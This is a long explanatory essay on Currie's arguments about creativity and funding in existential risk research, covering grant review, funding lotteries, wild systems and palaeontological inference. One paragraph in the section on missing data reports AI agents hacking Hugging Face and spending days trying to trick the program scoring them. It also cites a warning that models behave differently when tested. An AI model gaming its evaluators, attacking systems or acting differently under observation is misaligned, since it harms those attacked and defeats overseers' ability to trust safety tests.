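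A larger body of research supports this, according to the literature survey in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang 2026). In 2018 Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of grant peer review. They concluded that it predicts later performance weakly at best, and that its best-documented effect is a bias against innovative work. In 2025 Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH reviewers deciding on renewals appear to penalise investigators for changing direction. This is close to what Currie means by conservatism, because an investigator who changes direction is searching somewhere new.

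Bias against novelty matters more if panels are also poor at picking successful projects, and the evidence on that is mixed. One study followed 6,873 heart and lung grants over thirty years. In a randomly chosen pair where one grant led to a paper in the top tenth by citations and the other did not, the panel would have ranked the successful grant higher about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, a blog post on the same literature, concludes that reviewers do substantially better than chance, particularly for the most influential papers.

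Most of these studies are flawed because researchers can usually follow only funded projects, all of which had good scores. A panel might be very good at separating the best quarter of proposals from the rest and still look useless when judged only on its ranking within that quarter.

Haining Wang's own study avoids the flaw by following rejected work. It examines a proposed remedy, the *golden ticket*, which lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average and gets the money, although no reviewer is excited about it. If bold ideas tend to divide reviewers like this, averaging will eliminate them, and a golden ticket would rescue some. Rejected proposals with at least one supporter are fairly common. In four sections of a Swiss funding call, 53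 of 239 unfunded proposals (22.2%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

Wang studied 10,625 papers that a major machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The study compared several rules for accepting a few more of them by checking how often the papers each rule would have chosen were later cited. One rule favoured papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, measured by the gap between the two highest scores after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Another chose the papers with the highest average scores. When the extra places equalled 10% of the number of papers accepted that year, the papers with the highest averages ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a single enthusiastic reviewer (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as choosing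 at random.

This counts against the idea that averaging scores screens out the best work, at least in one field. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because a very original paper can attract few citations for years. Wang could also verify later citations for only 69.8% of the eligible papers. A gap between scores is an imperfect stand-in for a golden ticket, since a reviewer with only one ticket would think carefully about where to use it. Finally, a rejected paper already exists and can be published elsewhere, whereas rejecting a proposal may mean that nobody does the research.

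Disagreement among reviewers may also be a poor sign of novelty. A study of 49 journals, which Wang cites, found that reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. This fits Boudreau's finding that reviewers gave novel proposals lower scores but disagreed no more about them than about others. If reviewers agree in disliking a new idea, none of them will argue for it.

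The evidence is better for changing how long funders wait for results and who chooses the projects. Wang considers the clearest case to be a 2011 study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which found more exceptional work under a Howard Hughes Medical Institute scheme that tolerated failure over a long period and supported people rather than particular projects. Because the institute chooses scientists who are already very successful, any such comparison depends on finding equally accomplished scientists with ordinary grants. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves. They favour proposals that reviewers disagree about and those that reviewers describe as creative, and a 2024 study found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance.

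### Transformative grants and permissive journals

Currie mentions two remedies already in use when he wrote. One is the NSF's "transformative" grants, meant for exploratory research. Three years earlier, Stanford had criticised the agency for mostly urging reviewers to support transformative research and requiring them to comment on each proposal's transformative potential, while the same kind of panel still ranked the same kind of proposal. Stanford makes this complaint about several other special programmes in the United States and Europe, and cites a study of the European Research Council that traced the problem to peer review itself. Reviewers have to judge proposals against current knowledge, so they are badly placed to judge one that departs from it.

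Currie recommends allocating research funding by several methods. Some could go to people instead of projects, and some to prizes for solving a stated problem, as in the eighteenth century. He expects more failures as well as more breakthroughs, since much of the research that experts consider unpromising really is.

The journal *PLOS ONE*, Currie's other example, publishes any result that reviewers consider methodologically sound, whether or not they find it important. This helps scientists publish negative results and papers that belong to no discipline, but it doesn't help them find the money and time to do the research. A hiring committee may also still value such a paper less than one in a leading journal of the discipline, and Currie's account of careers implies that this is what young researchers worry about.

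### The case for drawing lots

Avin has worked on a more radical proposal: awarding some grants by lottery. The idea arose independently in several academic fields. Avin's *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), which appeared in the same special issue as Currie's paper, reviews the arguments and compares them with the schemes that funders had adopted by then. His policy paper covers the cost and fairness of a lottery.

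Panel decisions already depend a lot on chance. Graves and colleagues studied 2,705 proposals that the Australian medical research council received in 2009, each scored by seven, nine or eleven reviewers. To see how much depended on who happened to be on the panel, they drew new sets of scores at random from the original ones, allowing repeats. For example, the scores 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 (average 5.14) might be redrawn as 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 9 (average 5.57). After many redraws, 9% of proposals were always above the funding line, 61% were always below it, and 29% were sometimes above and sometimes below. Avin concludes that peer review already works somewhat like a lottery for this middle group, except that it costs more and nobody admits the role of chance.

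The costs fall mainly on applicants. Researchers who applied to the same council in March 2012 spent an estimated 550 working years on their proposals. That time was worth about 14% of the council's funding budget, and 79% of the proposals failed. Spending more time on a proposal made no detectable difference to its chances of being funded.

Avin adapts a design published in 1998 by the statistician Boyle, who used selection for British grammar schools as an example. These schools took the top quarter of children in an intelligence test at age eleven. Boyle estimated the test's errors and proposed admitting the top 5% outright, rejecting the bottom 55%, and holding a *graduated lottery* for the 40% in between. The organisers would divide this middle group into four equal bands by score, draw three-quarters of the lowest band, add them to the next band, draw three-quarters of that combined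 group, and so on up to the highest band. A child in the highest band would have a 75% chance of a place, and children in the lower bands would have chances of about 56%, 42% and 32%.

Statisticians objected that the child with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one, so a lottery would throw away information. They argued that random errors in the test already work as a fair lottery. Boyle replied that scores above a certain level may no longer predict achievement, that a test may be biased against some kinds of talent, and that a lottery gives an organisation a more varied intake. Avin thinks the first reply is even stronger for grants, because there is no evidence that panel scores are reliable in any range. Wang's later results give some reason to doubt this, because average scores did carry some information about rejected conference papers and did better than a lottery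 over the same pool.

Variety is the consideration closest to Currie's definition of a creative community. A panel that judges each proposal separately could fund twenty excellent projects that all explore the same small area, even if each decision was reasonable. A lottery among varied proposals would probably spread the awards more widely. Models of science funding support this, but they also show that a lottery loses some of the benefit of expert knowledge.

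How much variety a lottery adds depends on when the draw takes place. Most schemes use peer review to remove weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest. If reviewers mark down novel ideas, those ideas may never reach the draw. If the old system already worked like a lottery for proposals near the funding cutoff, an official lottery among the same proposals would change little except the cost and appearance of the process.

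### What the lotteries have shown

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began its Explorer Grants in 2013 and was the first major government agency to award grants by lottery. Another New Zealand programme and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany followed in 2017. According to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, a Volkswagen panel removed the weaker applications and chose the strongest for half of the money. The foundation then drew the other winners at random from those left. The Austrian Science Fund announced a similar half-and-half scheme at the end of 2019. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties.

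*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also lists the British Academy, Science Foundation Ireland and the European Research Council. The European Research Council's inclusion is doubtful, because *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review from the same year, counts it among agencies that had explored the idea without adopting it. The Swedish research council Formas has a partly random procedure for a 2025 call, according to the references in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026). *Introduction: Peer Review and/or Lottery?* reports that Volkswagen has finished its trial.

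Many arguments for these schemes have little to do with creativity. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, recommended a lottery among the best proposals partly because it would reduce bias and make grantees more diverse in seniority, race and gender. A scheme could do both and still fund conventional research. It could also save a great deal of money without changing which topics scientists study.

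The most detailed trial measured fairness and cost. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied Freiraum, a German programme that funds innovation in higher education. In 2022 the programme reviewed proposals on a first-come, first-served basis. From 2023 applicants instead sent a short summary, and only those who won a draw wrote a full proposal for reviewers to assess. In 2024 the programme received 6,033 summaries, drew 500 and funded 152 projects.

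Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022 and about 45% in each of the next two years. Their share of the awards rose from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%. The rise in awards is less certain than the rise in applications. The researchers used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would not show a significant rise in awards at the usual 5% level in either year. Comparing years also can't rule out other causes. The earlier system was unusual and may have favoured people who had time to write a proposal quickly.

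Luebber and colleagues estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in working time, compared with €13.13 million if everyone had gone straight to full proposals. The second figure is hypothetical and relies partly on applicants' guesses about whether they would have written a full proposal. A large saving is still plausible, because full proposals take most of the hours and the draw came before most applicants had to write one. A lottery at the end of the process saves much less, because every applicant has already done the work.

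The applicants surveyed were almost evenly split, with 49.6% preferring the lottery-first approach and 47.8% the conventional one, but only 35.1% favoured the lottery on fairness alone. For *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had applied for New Zealand's Explorer Grants. Support there was stronger, at roughly two to one in favour of randomisation according to Wang. New Zealand holds its draw after reviewers have screened the proposals, which may make it easier to accept.

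The evidence about creativity is much thinner. The Volkswagen Foundation's *8 theses for a lot element in research funding* credit the lottery with more diverse results and cite accompanying research that found it encouraged riskier proposals, but they give no figures. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* reported that grant recipients agreed the lottery helped niche subjects. These are the views of a funder that wanted riskier research and of people who received its grants. The Danish foundation Villum has given each of its reviewers a kind of golden ticket since 2017, and the published study of that scheme also relies on interviews and surveys, in which grantees describe how risky they think their work is. The NSF proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request but has no results yet.

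If applicants send in bolder proposals when they know that chance plays a part, this may matter more than the draw itself. Stanford worries that scientists tone down their ideas before any panel sees them, and a lottery could reduce that pressure even if it picked no better than reviewers do. To find out, a funder would have to compare the novelty of applications before and after introducing a lottery, perhaps using the kind of keyword measure that Boudreau's team applied to proposals. It could also ask its panel to choose a full set of winners from the same pool before the draw, then count the different topics and methods in each set. This would come close to measuring creativity in Currie's community sense, without years of waiting for citations. The funder would first have to decide what counts as a different topic, which Currie's definition leaves open.

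## What makes existential risk hard to study

If grant panels and journals steer scientists towards familiar work, this harms existential risk research only if that research needs a different kind of work. To show that it does, Currie describes the field's epistemic situation. He thinks people's power to build new technologies has outgrown their ability to predict and control the results. This leaves researchers with four difficulties. The events are unprecedented, the systems involved are hard to separate into parts, nobody knows which dangers to include, and the subject attracts public attention. Currie doesn't claim that every existential risk presents all four difficulties, but he thinks they overlap enough to describe a typical case.

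### No past cases to learn from

Scientists usually need several examples of a kind of event to develop a theory of it, and there are no examples of a technology wiping out humanity. Geologists, by contrast, can study past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, which leave marks in the rock, so they can estimate how often these happen and how they affect the climate and living things.

Humanity's past survival is better evidence about natural risks than about risks from new technology. Currie notes that humans have lasted about a hundred thousand years without a natural event killing them all, which makes it plausible that they are safe from such events for the next hundred. A rough calculation can assume that natural extinction is equally likely every year. If the yearly chance were above about 3 in 100,000, humans would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long, and even at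 that rate the risk over a century is only 0.3%. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, so the same reasoning rules out only yearly chances of nuclear catastrophe above about 3.7%, and at that rate a catastrophe within a century would be almost certain. For a technology invented last year, survival so far rules out almost no level of risk.

The figure for natural events may also be too reassuring. If humans had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find a record without human extinction. That record also covers the survival of the species, not of modern civilisation. Currie remarks that the line between natural and human-caused risks has a "shelf-life", because the scale of a natural disaster depends partly on how people have prepared for it. It also depends on what they have come to rely on, such as satellites, which a solar storm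 could destroy today but which did not exist in 1600.

The lack of data causes practical problems for governments. Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can state the probability of a harm with reasonable confidence. They often can't do this for unprecedented or extremely rare catastrophes, but leaving them out could seriously distort the analysis.

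Researchers who can't count past cases have to find other kinds of evidence, so the lack of data is a good reason to use many methods. It is a weaker reason to pursue unlikely hypotheses. Guessing does little harm when an experiment can refute a bad guess within weeks, but without such experiments bad guesses accumulate, which is roughly what Rovelli thinks has happened in physics.

Researchers can also break an unprecedented event into parts that have happened before. No nuclear war has ended civilisation, but there have been false alarms, accidents with warheads and fires that destroyed whole cities. An analyst can study each of these and try to combine the results.

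Currie counts AI among the typical existential risks, and evidence about AI that is newer than his paper allows a test of the claim about missing data. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warns that AI models can change their behaviour depending on context, which makes safety tests harder to trust. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents spent days on coordinated attempts to trick the program scoring them. Researchers therefore have direct evidence of some dangerous behaviour, and "no data" no longer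 fairly describes that part of the subject. However, nobody has observed an extinction or the steps by which such behaviour might lead to one.

### Wild systems

Evidence about the parts of a catastrophe is enough only if the parts behave together as they do separately. Currie thinks they often don't, and calls the systems involved "wild", a term he developed with the philosopher Kirsten Walsh. *Newton on Islandworld* (Currie and Walsh 2018) explains the term with an imaginary planet that has one continent and many islands. Three laws determine how many species live on an island. An island has more species if it is larger, nearer the equator or nearer the continent.

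A biologist who wanted to test the law about size would look for islands that differ only in size. Suppose there are none, because every large island is also close to the equator. She then has to test the laws in combination, by checking whether all three together predict the number of species. Currie and Walsh call this entanglement *interference*. Now suppose that earthquakes occasionally sink part of an island without reducing its number of species. The law about size is still true when no earthquake intervenes, but it has become a poorer guide to real islands. Currie and Walsh call such outside shocks *noise*. The two properties give four kinds of system:

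| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Little interference** | Tame: scientists can test one factor at a time, and the results hold elsewhere (some physics and chemistry) | Noisy: scientists can test one factor at a time, but the results are a poor guide outside the laboratory (animal behaviour) |
| **Much interference** | Quiet: scientists have to test several factors together, but can then predict well (astrophysics) | Wild: scientists can't isolate the factors, and exceptions are common (ecology, economies) |

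Currie and Walsh offer these examples tentatively. A system is wild only in comparison with others, and its classification also depends on what scientists know and can build. If the biologist could make her own islands, she would face much less interference. Currie and Walsh use the scheme to suggest why Isaac Newton studied light mainly by experiment and the planets mainly by mathematics. He could isolate a ray of light but not a planet, although planets move very regularly.

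Currie's main example of a wild system in existential risk is an extreme solar flare. He writes that it would kill the roughly half a million people in the air at any moment, knock out all satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer. Specialists could estimate these effects one at a time, but the knock-on effects are harder to estimate. For example, engineers might be unable to repair the power grid because communications had failed, while communications stayed down because there was no power. Hospitals would depend on both, so a study of hospitals alone would miss most of what affected them. Even a good model of the whole system could be wrong if a war broke out in the same month. Currie adds that civilisation might collapse through a cascade of smaller disasters, none of them sufficient alone.

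The example also shows that his four difficulties need not occur together. Astronomers can watch the sun and other stars flare, so the event that starts the disaster has precedents, but the loss of satellites by a society that depends on them would be unprecedented.

Wild systems give researchers as strong a reason to share standards as to work across disciplines. The biologist can test her laws in combination only if everybody measures islands the same way. If power engineers describe a blackout by megawatts lost, but hospital planners need to know how many hours it will last, nobody can join their models until they agree on a common description. Developing shared standards is slow work near the core of each subject, and it doesn't require anyone to try a solution they think unlikely.

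### Dangers nobody has thought of

Not knowing that solar flares are dangerous is a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing how likely one is. Currie calls it "2nd-order uncertainty", and it applies to research questions as well as risks. He compares research to exploring a landscape in which the peaks are important discoveries. Existential risk researchers don't know whether the landscape has many peaks or few, or even how far it extends. The topics they now study range from asteroids and nuclear politics to worries raised by *Fermi's paradox*, the puzzle that humans have seen no sign of other civilisations in a universe with room for many. One possible explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

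Currie's best reason for wide exploration is that some dangers may still be unknown. People who study only the known dangers won't find these, however careful they are. Currie also argues that researchers lose little by making leaps when nobody knows where the good answers lie, and this applies most clearly to unknown dangers.

Even so, Currie concludes that the field should ideally look for "systematic means" of identifying risks, which sounds more like a checklist than a leap. A team could list everything people need to survive, such as food, water and breathable air, and ask what could destroy each of them worldwide. Such a search would be wide and also methodical, so it might count as creative for the community while every member searched cold. (Colleagues of Currie's at CSER were already working on a classification of existential risks.)

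Wide exploration also produces more scenarios than anybody can study. In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a set of slides for a conference in Paris, Wiener (2010) warns that scenarios multiply as their probability falls, and that governments mustn't let them cause paralysis. Suppose ten dangers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and ten thousand each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The total risk from each group is about 1%, but studying the unlikelier dangers one by one would take a thousand times as many projects. A field that searches widely therefore needs some rule for dropping ideas, and Currie says little about what that rule should be.

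### Working in front of the public

Human extinction is a popular subject for films and headlines, and Currie thinks this puts researchers in an awkward position. A young science will get many things wrong, and with improbable events it can be hard to tell when it gets something right. Suppose a group estimates the yearly chance of some disaster at 1%, and the true figure is 0.1%. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is about 90% under the group's estimate and 99% under the true figure. The public would therefore learn very little from ten such years about whether the group was wrong, but might still see the estimate as a failed prophecy.

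Currie sees a danger that politicians will take an early, mistaken result too seriously and act rashly, and an opposite danger that the public will stop listening after several warnings come to nothing.

An announcement of one of Currie's lectures shows how the press can narrow the subject. He was due to speak in London on 25 April 2018 on how to develop a science of existential risk, and The Register, the technology news site that organised the event, advertised it under the headline "AI turning on us?" Anyone who read only the headline would have expected a talk about hostile machines, but the text also mentions meteor strikes, eruptions, climate change and gene editing, and quotes Currie on the need to rethink "what science looks like, and perhaps the role of scientists in society".

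Publicity doesn't guarantee concern, however. Jonathan Wiener, the Duke University law professor who made the Paris slides, argues that people neglect the rarest catastrophes, and calls this the *tragedy of the uncommons*. The name is a play on the tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery. People can learn from experience to prevent that tragedy because they see the fish disappear, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once.

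Wiener gives three main reasons for the neglect:

- **Unavailability.** People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of these dangers. New safety rules often follow a crisis that alarmed the public, but here there has been no crisis.
- **Mass numbing.** People may care less about each victim as the number of victims grows, and sometimes less about the whole disaster. Currie, citing a 2016 article by Wiener, mentions two possible explanations. People may feel overwhelmed and doubt that they can help, or they may respond to named individuals more than to faceless crowds.
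- **Underdeterrence.** Courts and regulators influence behaviour by threatening penalties, but a large enough catastrophe might destroy the courts and regulators themselves. Expected bailouts can have a similar effect, because a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid ruin.

The public usually worries more than experts do about unusual but memorable dangers. But in the slides, Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about extreme risks, such as global financial collapse, a pandemic, an asteroid, or germs brought back from space. This is a hypothesis, since his diagram of it is a sketch without survey data.

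According to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture he gave there, Wiener thinks the best argument for taking precautions early is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may make another more likely.

Wiener mainly explains why governments do too little about rare catastrophes, not why scientists know too little about them. The two problems are connected because, as Currie says, any science needs some public goodwill. But Currie worries about overreaction and Wiener about neglect, and a researcher who tries to prevent one may contribute to the other, whether by toning down a warning to avoid panic or by making it vivid to overcome numbness. People may overreact to some risks and neglect others, so researchers probably need evidence about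 how people respond to each one.

Public attention is not a reason for hot search, in which researchers try many unlikely ideas. The publisher's summary of a 2024 reprint of Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* lists public engagement among the reasons the field should prioritize creativity. In the paper itself, Currie concludes only that researchers must communicate delicately, and he also lists the public eye among the pressures that make scientists conservative. A community engaged in hot search will be wrong more often, which does more harm when journalists report every idea. Researchers might explore freely among themselves and apply a stricter standard to what they announce, but this would take discipline, and outsiders might see it as secrecy.

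### Good fear and bad fear

Currie returned to the public's role in a talk in Lisbon after the Covid pandemic had begun. Currie thinks fear can be right or wrong, though people often regard it as irrational. Someone who stands too close to the edge of a cliff has good reason to be afraid, and the fear makes her step back. For Currie, fear is good when it correctly identifies a way in which a person is vulnerable and moves her to do something about it. It is bad if it gets the danger wrong, leaves her frozen, or drives her to do the wrong thing.

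Currie describes three conditions that make a society's fears less useful. People who are powerless, or feel they are, can't act on their fears. People who get confusing information can't tell which dangers are real. People in very unequal societies may be right that they are vulnerable but lack the means to change it. He suggests that many of the countries that did worst in the pandemic had these problems, although he gives no figures.

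Critics sometimes accuse existential risk researchers of spreading fear. Currie answers with a comparison that he credits to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. A homeowner who worries about fire buys insurance, so that a fire would be less ruinous. Similarly, a society can have a small community of people who think about disasters and how to reduce them, so that everybody else needn't spend all their time on it. The comparison describes the division of labour well. But a fire inspector might fit better than an insurer, since insurers set their prices by counting thousands of fires, and nobody could collect a payment after human extinction.

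In the 2018 paper, Currie mostly discusses how public reactions might affect the science, but in his Lisbon talk he discusses how the science might help the public. For fear to be good, he says, a warning has to be accurate and give people something to do. This standard is demanding because researchers who study unprecedented events will often be unsure whether their warnings are accurate.

### Acting before the facts are in

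Currie doesn't think these difficulties are insurmountable, since other sciences share many of them. One such science is conservation biology. In *What is Conservation Biology?*, Soulé (1985) called it a *crisis discipline* because its practitioners have to act before they know all the facts. He compared its relation to ecology with surgery's relation to physiology.

His example was western New Guinea, where logging and resettlement were advancing so fast that the Indonesian government decided to establish national parks. Biologists had never visited two of the largest areas recommended, but they thought these probably contained species found nowhere else, and later expeditions confirmed this. The government set the parks' boundaries in 1981, and by 1985 development had ruled out all but minor changes to them. If everyone had waited for a full survey, there might have been much less left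 to protect.

Currie finds three similarities between crisis disciplines and existential risk research. A crisis discipline recruits anyone whose expertise helps it reach its goal, so conservation biology, for example, includes vets and land managers as well as ecologists. People in crisis disciplines also want to improve the world as well as describe it, and they have to tolerate uncertainty when they give advice.

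These similarities support early action more than hot search. People in a hurry usually rely on what they already know. A surgeon whose patient is bleeding will use a standard procedure if it is likely to work, which reinforcement learning researchers would call exploitation. Soulé proposed shared principles from which conservation biologists could derive rules for action. One was that a population's risk of dying out through chance events rises steeply below a threshold somewhere between 10 and 30 individuals. He also thought that ecosystems need to be studied as wholes, but warned against the romantic idea that anyone can understand a complex system without technical studies of its components.

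Conservation biology later acquired its own society, many journals and thousands of professionals, according to *Revisiting Soule 1985* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2021). On Currie's account, journals and professional careers tend to make scientists cautious. Even so, Kareiva and Marvier rewrote Soulé's founding principles in *What is Conservation Science?* (2012) to take more account of the role of people in nature. A crisis discipline can apparently develop common standards and still revise its ideas.

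The two fields also differ greatly in how easily researchers can check their guesses. The biologists could go to New Guinea and find out whether they were right. If a government takes a precaution against an engineered plague and no plague comes, nobody can easily tell whether the precaution worked. Soulé's tolerance of uncertainty is therefore riskier in the study of existential risk, where mistakes are harder to correct.

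### From many disciplines to creativity

Currie draws on conservation biology and palaeontology to conclude that a science of existential risk should be "multi-disciplinary, pluralistic, opportunistic". He says that such a science is creative in his sense, because its members spread out over the solution space.

This step assumes that people with different training will explore different answers. Suppose a volcanologist, an agricultural economist and a historian all study whether a huge eruption would cause a worldwide famine. They use three kinds of evidence to test one hypothesis. A physicist who works alone and considers twenty strange ways the world might end covers many hypotheses with hardly any variety of evidence. Currie allows for both cases when he says the search can be thought of as covering sources of evidence instead of solutions, but a community that covers many of one may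 cover few of the other.

The step also treats opportunism as hot search, but an opportunist is often like the mechanic with her piece of wire, whose well-founded guesses count as cold search.

Currie also wants a varied community for reasons of fairness. Existential risks threaten everyone, so he thinks the benefits of the technologies behind them shouldn't go mainly to a privileged few. He argues that barriers to minorities and to scientists from poorer countries make it harder for research to serve everyone fairly, and probably make research less productive too.

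The distinction between varied evidence and varied hypotheses matters when changing incentives, because changes to journals and promotion would help the three specialists, whereas the physicist needs a funder who tolerates failure. The lack of past cases and the wildness of the systems are good reasons to help the specialists. Almost the only reason to fund the physicist is that there may be dangers nobody has thought of.

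## The historical sciences as a model

Currie's main examples of successful wide search come from palaeontology, geology and archaeology, where evidence is scarce. Philosophers of science have usually started from physics and chemistry instead. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Currie's 2018 book, *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, quotes him asking how things might have been different if the standard examples of evidence had been rocks and ruins.

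### Betting on the past

New Zealand once had moa, flightless birds up to three metres tall. Polynesian settlers arrived around the twelfth century, and within a few centuries the moa were gone. In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, Currie (2019) is willing to say we know the settlers were mostly to blame. He is much less sure of the *overkill hypothesis*, that humans caused the loss of large animals across much of the world during the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. These animals included mammoths, giant ground sloths and diprotodons, Australian marsupials weighing several tons.

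The moa died out only about 600 years ago, and New Zealand was so isolated that new arrivals such as the Polynesian rat must have come with people. In Australia the extinctions happened tens of thousands of years ago, and estimates of when people arrived vary widely. In North America, wolves spread alongside humans, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

Currie suspects that the general hypothesis is false, but he is optimistic that scientists who pursue it will probably learn a lot about the extinctions, whether or not it is true. A pessimist expects little from such research and often recommends more cautious methods. Currie thinks scientists and funders can't avoid taking a side, because they have to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

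Pessimists argue that scientists can learn about the past only from *traces*, the remains of past events. Traces decay, and those that survive are often too few or too distorted to decide between hypotheses. The philosopher Derek Turner wrote in 2007 that if fossilisation destroyed every dinosaur heart, nobody can do anything about it. In another review of the book, *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Miyake compares extinct animals with subatomic particles. Nobody can observe either directly, but physicists can at least manipulate particles.

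Currie has two replies. Scientists can get more out of traces than anyone would expect, and they also have evidence of other kinds.

### The marsupial lion

*Thylacoleo carnifex*, the "marsupial lion", lived in Australia until about 45,000 years ago. Most specimens weighed between 100 and 160 kilograms, about as much as a lioness, according to Tetrapod Zoology's *Thylacoleo, the Incredible Marsupial Lion* (2025). Its teeth, however, were very unlike a big cat's. Palaeontologists had no reasonably complete skeleton until 1966. In *Marsupial Lions & Methodological Omnivory*, Currie (2015) describes three studies in which researchers worked out from the bones how it lived.

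In 1988 Finch and Freedman studied the marsupial lion's limbs. Mammals with short forelimbs and long hindlimbs usually leap, whereas those with limbs of equal length usually run. An earlier anatomist had used such patterns to construct an imaginary "generalized mammal" with middling proportions. The ways an animal differs from it suggest how that animal moved. By this standard the marsupial lion was a moderately fast runner. Finch and Freedman also compared it with eleven living marsupials. It resembled the Tasmanian devil on many measures but the koala on some important ones, so it might have been a climber. They rejected this because such a heavy animal couldn't have climbed as a koala does. They concluded that it ran at medium speed, may have pounced on its prey, and probably held food in its long forelimbs.

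In 2005 Wroe and colleagues estimated how hard it could bite. Their method treats the skull as a lever and uses a formula from engineering for the stress on a section of bone when the animal bites:

σ = Fd ÷ (I/y)

Here σ is the stress, F is the force of the bite, and d is the distance from the biting tooth to the section. I measures how well the section's shape resists bending, and y is the distance from its centre to its surface. A deeper, thicker jaw has a larger I/y, so it can withstand a harder bite. The marsupial lion was about half as long as an adult African lion but could bite as hard. Wroe and colleagues then adjusted its bite force for body mass and compared the result with those of other carnivores. Wolves and wild dogs, which kill animals much larger than themselves, bite hard for their size, but bears don't. The marsupial lion's score suggested that it hunted large prey, perhaps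 including young diprotodons. It also had the largest shearing cheek teeth of any known carnivore, so it may have killed by slicing through the windpipe or major blood vessels.

In 2010 Goswami and colleagues digitised the skulls of living and extinct carnivores and plotted their shapes on several scales, one of which ran from wide skulls to long, narrow ones. The marsupial lion fell among the dog-like hunters, well away from the cats. Currie concludes that it was a stocky animal that killed large herbivores with a crushing bite, and that "bulldog" would suit it better than "lion".

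### How weak evidence adds up

Any one of these studies could mislead by itself. The aardwolf, for example, has about the same bite score as some bears and small cats, but it eats mostly termites. Some palaeontologists still think the marsupial lion climbed. In a 2009 study, researchers argued this from the animal's feet and pointed out that bears and gorillas climb trees. Currie replies that Finch and Freedman ruled out only climbing like a koala. That seems right, but it means the marsupial lion could still have climbed in some other way.

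A made-up example shows why several such studies are much better than one. Suppose a palaeontologist thinks the animal is as likely to have hunted large prey as not. She then makes three findings, each three times as likely if it did hunt large prey as if it didn't. One finding raises the probability from 50% to 75%, and all three raise it to 96% if they are independent. If they all relied on the same doubtful assumption, they could be wrong together, so the second and third would add much less.

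The evidence about the marsupial lion is only partly independent. The bite estimate and the comparison of shapes both use the skull, and all three studies assume that patterns found in other mammals also held for this one. Currie defends this assumption on the grounds that related animals tend to inherit the same traits and adapt to similar conditions in similar ways. He says the comparisons provide "some inferential grip, not certainty".

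Later research has supported parts of the picture. In *Ecomorphological determinations in the absence of living analogues*, Figueirido, Martín-Serra and Janis (2016) inferred from the elbow joint that the animal grasped or handled its prey much more than a lion does. Finch and Freedman had suggested something similar from limb bone lengths. When palaeontologists first reconstructed the complete skeleton, they found a stiff back and a heavy, inflexible tail. The animal probably stood like a giant Tasmanian devil, according to PBS's *New Fossils Reveal the Predatory Lifestyle of Australia’s ‘Top Marsupial Carnivore’*. The new bones could have contradicted the earlier work, so their agreement with it is some evidence in its favour.

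Currie has this kind of work in mind when he calls researchers methodological omnivores. They often build a tool for one particular question, as Wroe and colleagues did when they compared bites. A *methodological obligate* specialises in one kind of method and looks for the most decisive evidence that method can give. Currie and Avin later put simplified versions of both types into a computer simulation. Most real scientists probably fall somewhere between the two. In the marsupial lion case, each study used mainly one method, and the variety came from combining the studies. A field can therefore be omnivorous even if many of its members are specialists.

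Currie also points out that researchers had no reason to ask how large an animal can be and still climb like a koala until the limb measurements had made climbing a serious possibility. He calls this *investigative scaffolding*, because researchers have to establish one hypothesis before they can see what evidence would improve on it. He infers that people who judge a question hopeless at the start will usually underestimate how much evidence will eventually bear on it.

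### Evidence that is not a trace

Some evidence about a past event comes from other events with no causal connection to it. Currie's example is the kiwi, which has wings and lays eggs because its ancestors were birds. Other birds are therefore good evidence about these features. But kiwis also live in burrows, feed on grubs at night and rely on smell more than sight. Badgers do much the same, so biologists can use them to understand how these traits suit the kiwi's way of life. The comparison works only if the two animals evolved the traits independently. If both had inherited a keen nose from a common ancestor, the resemblance might show only that they were related.

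A badger is therefore a *partial analogy* for a kiwi. It can help answer some questions about kiwis, but not why they have feathers. In his paper on existential risk, Currie suggests that partial analogies can partly make up for the difficulty of studying a unique event, because researchers can use different cases to understand different parts of it.

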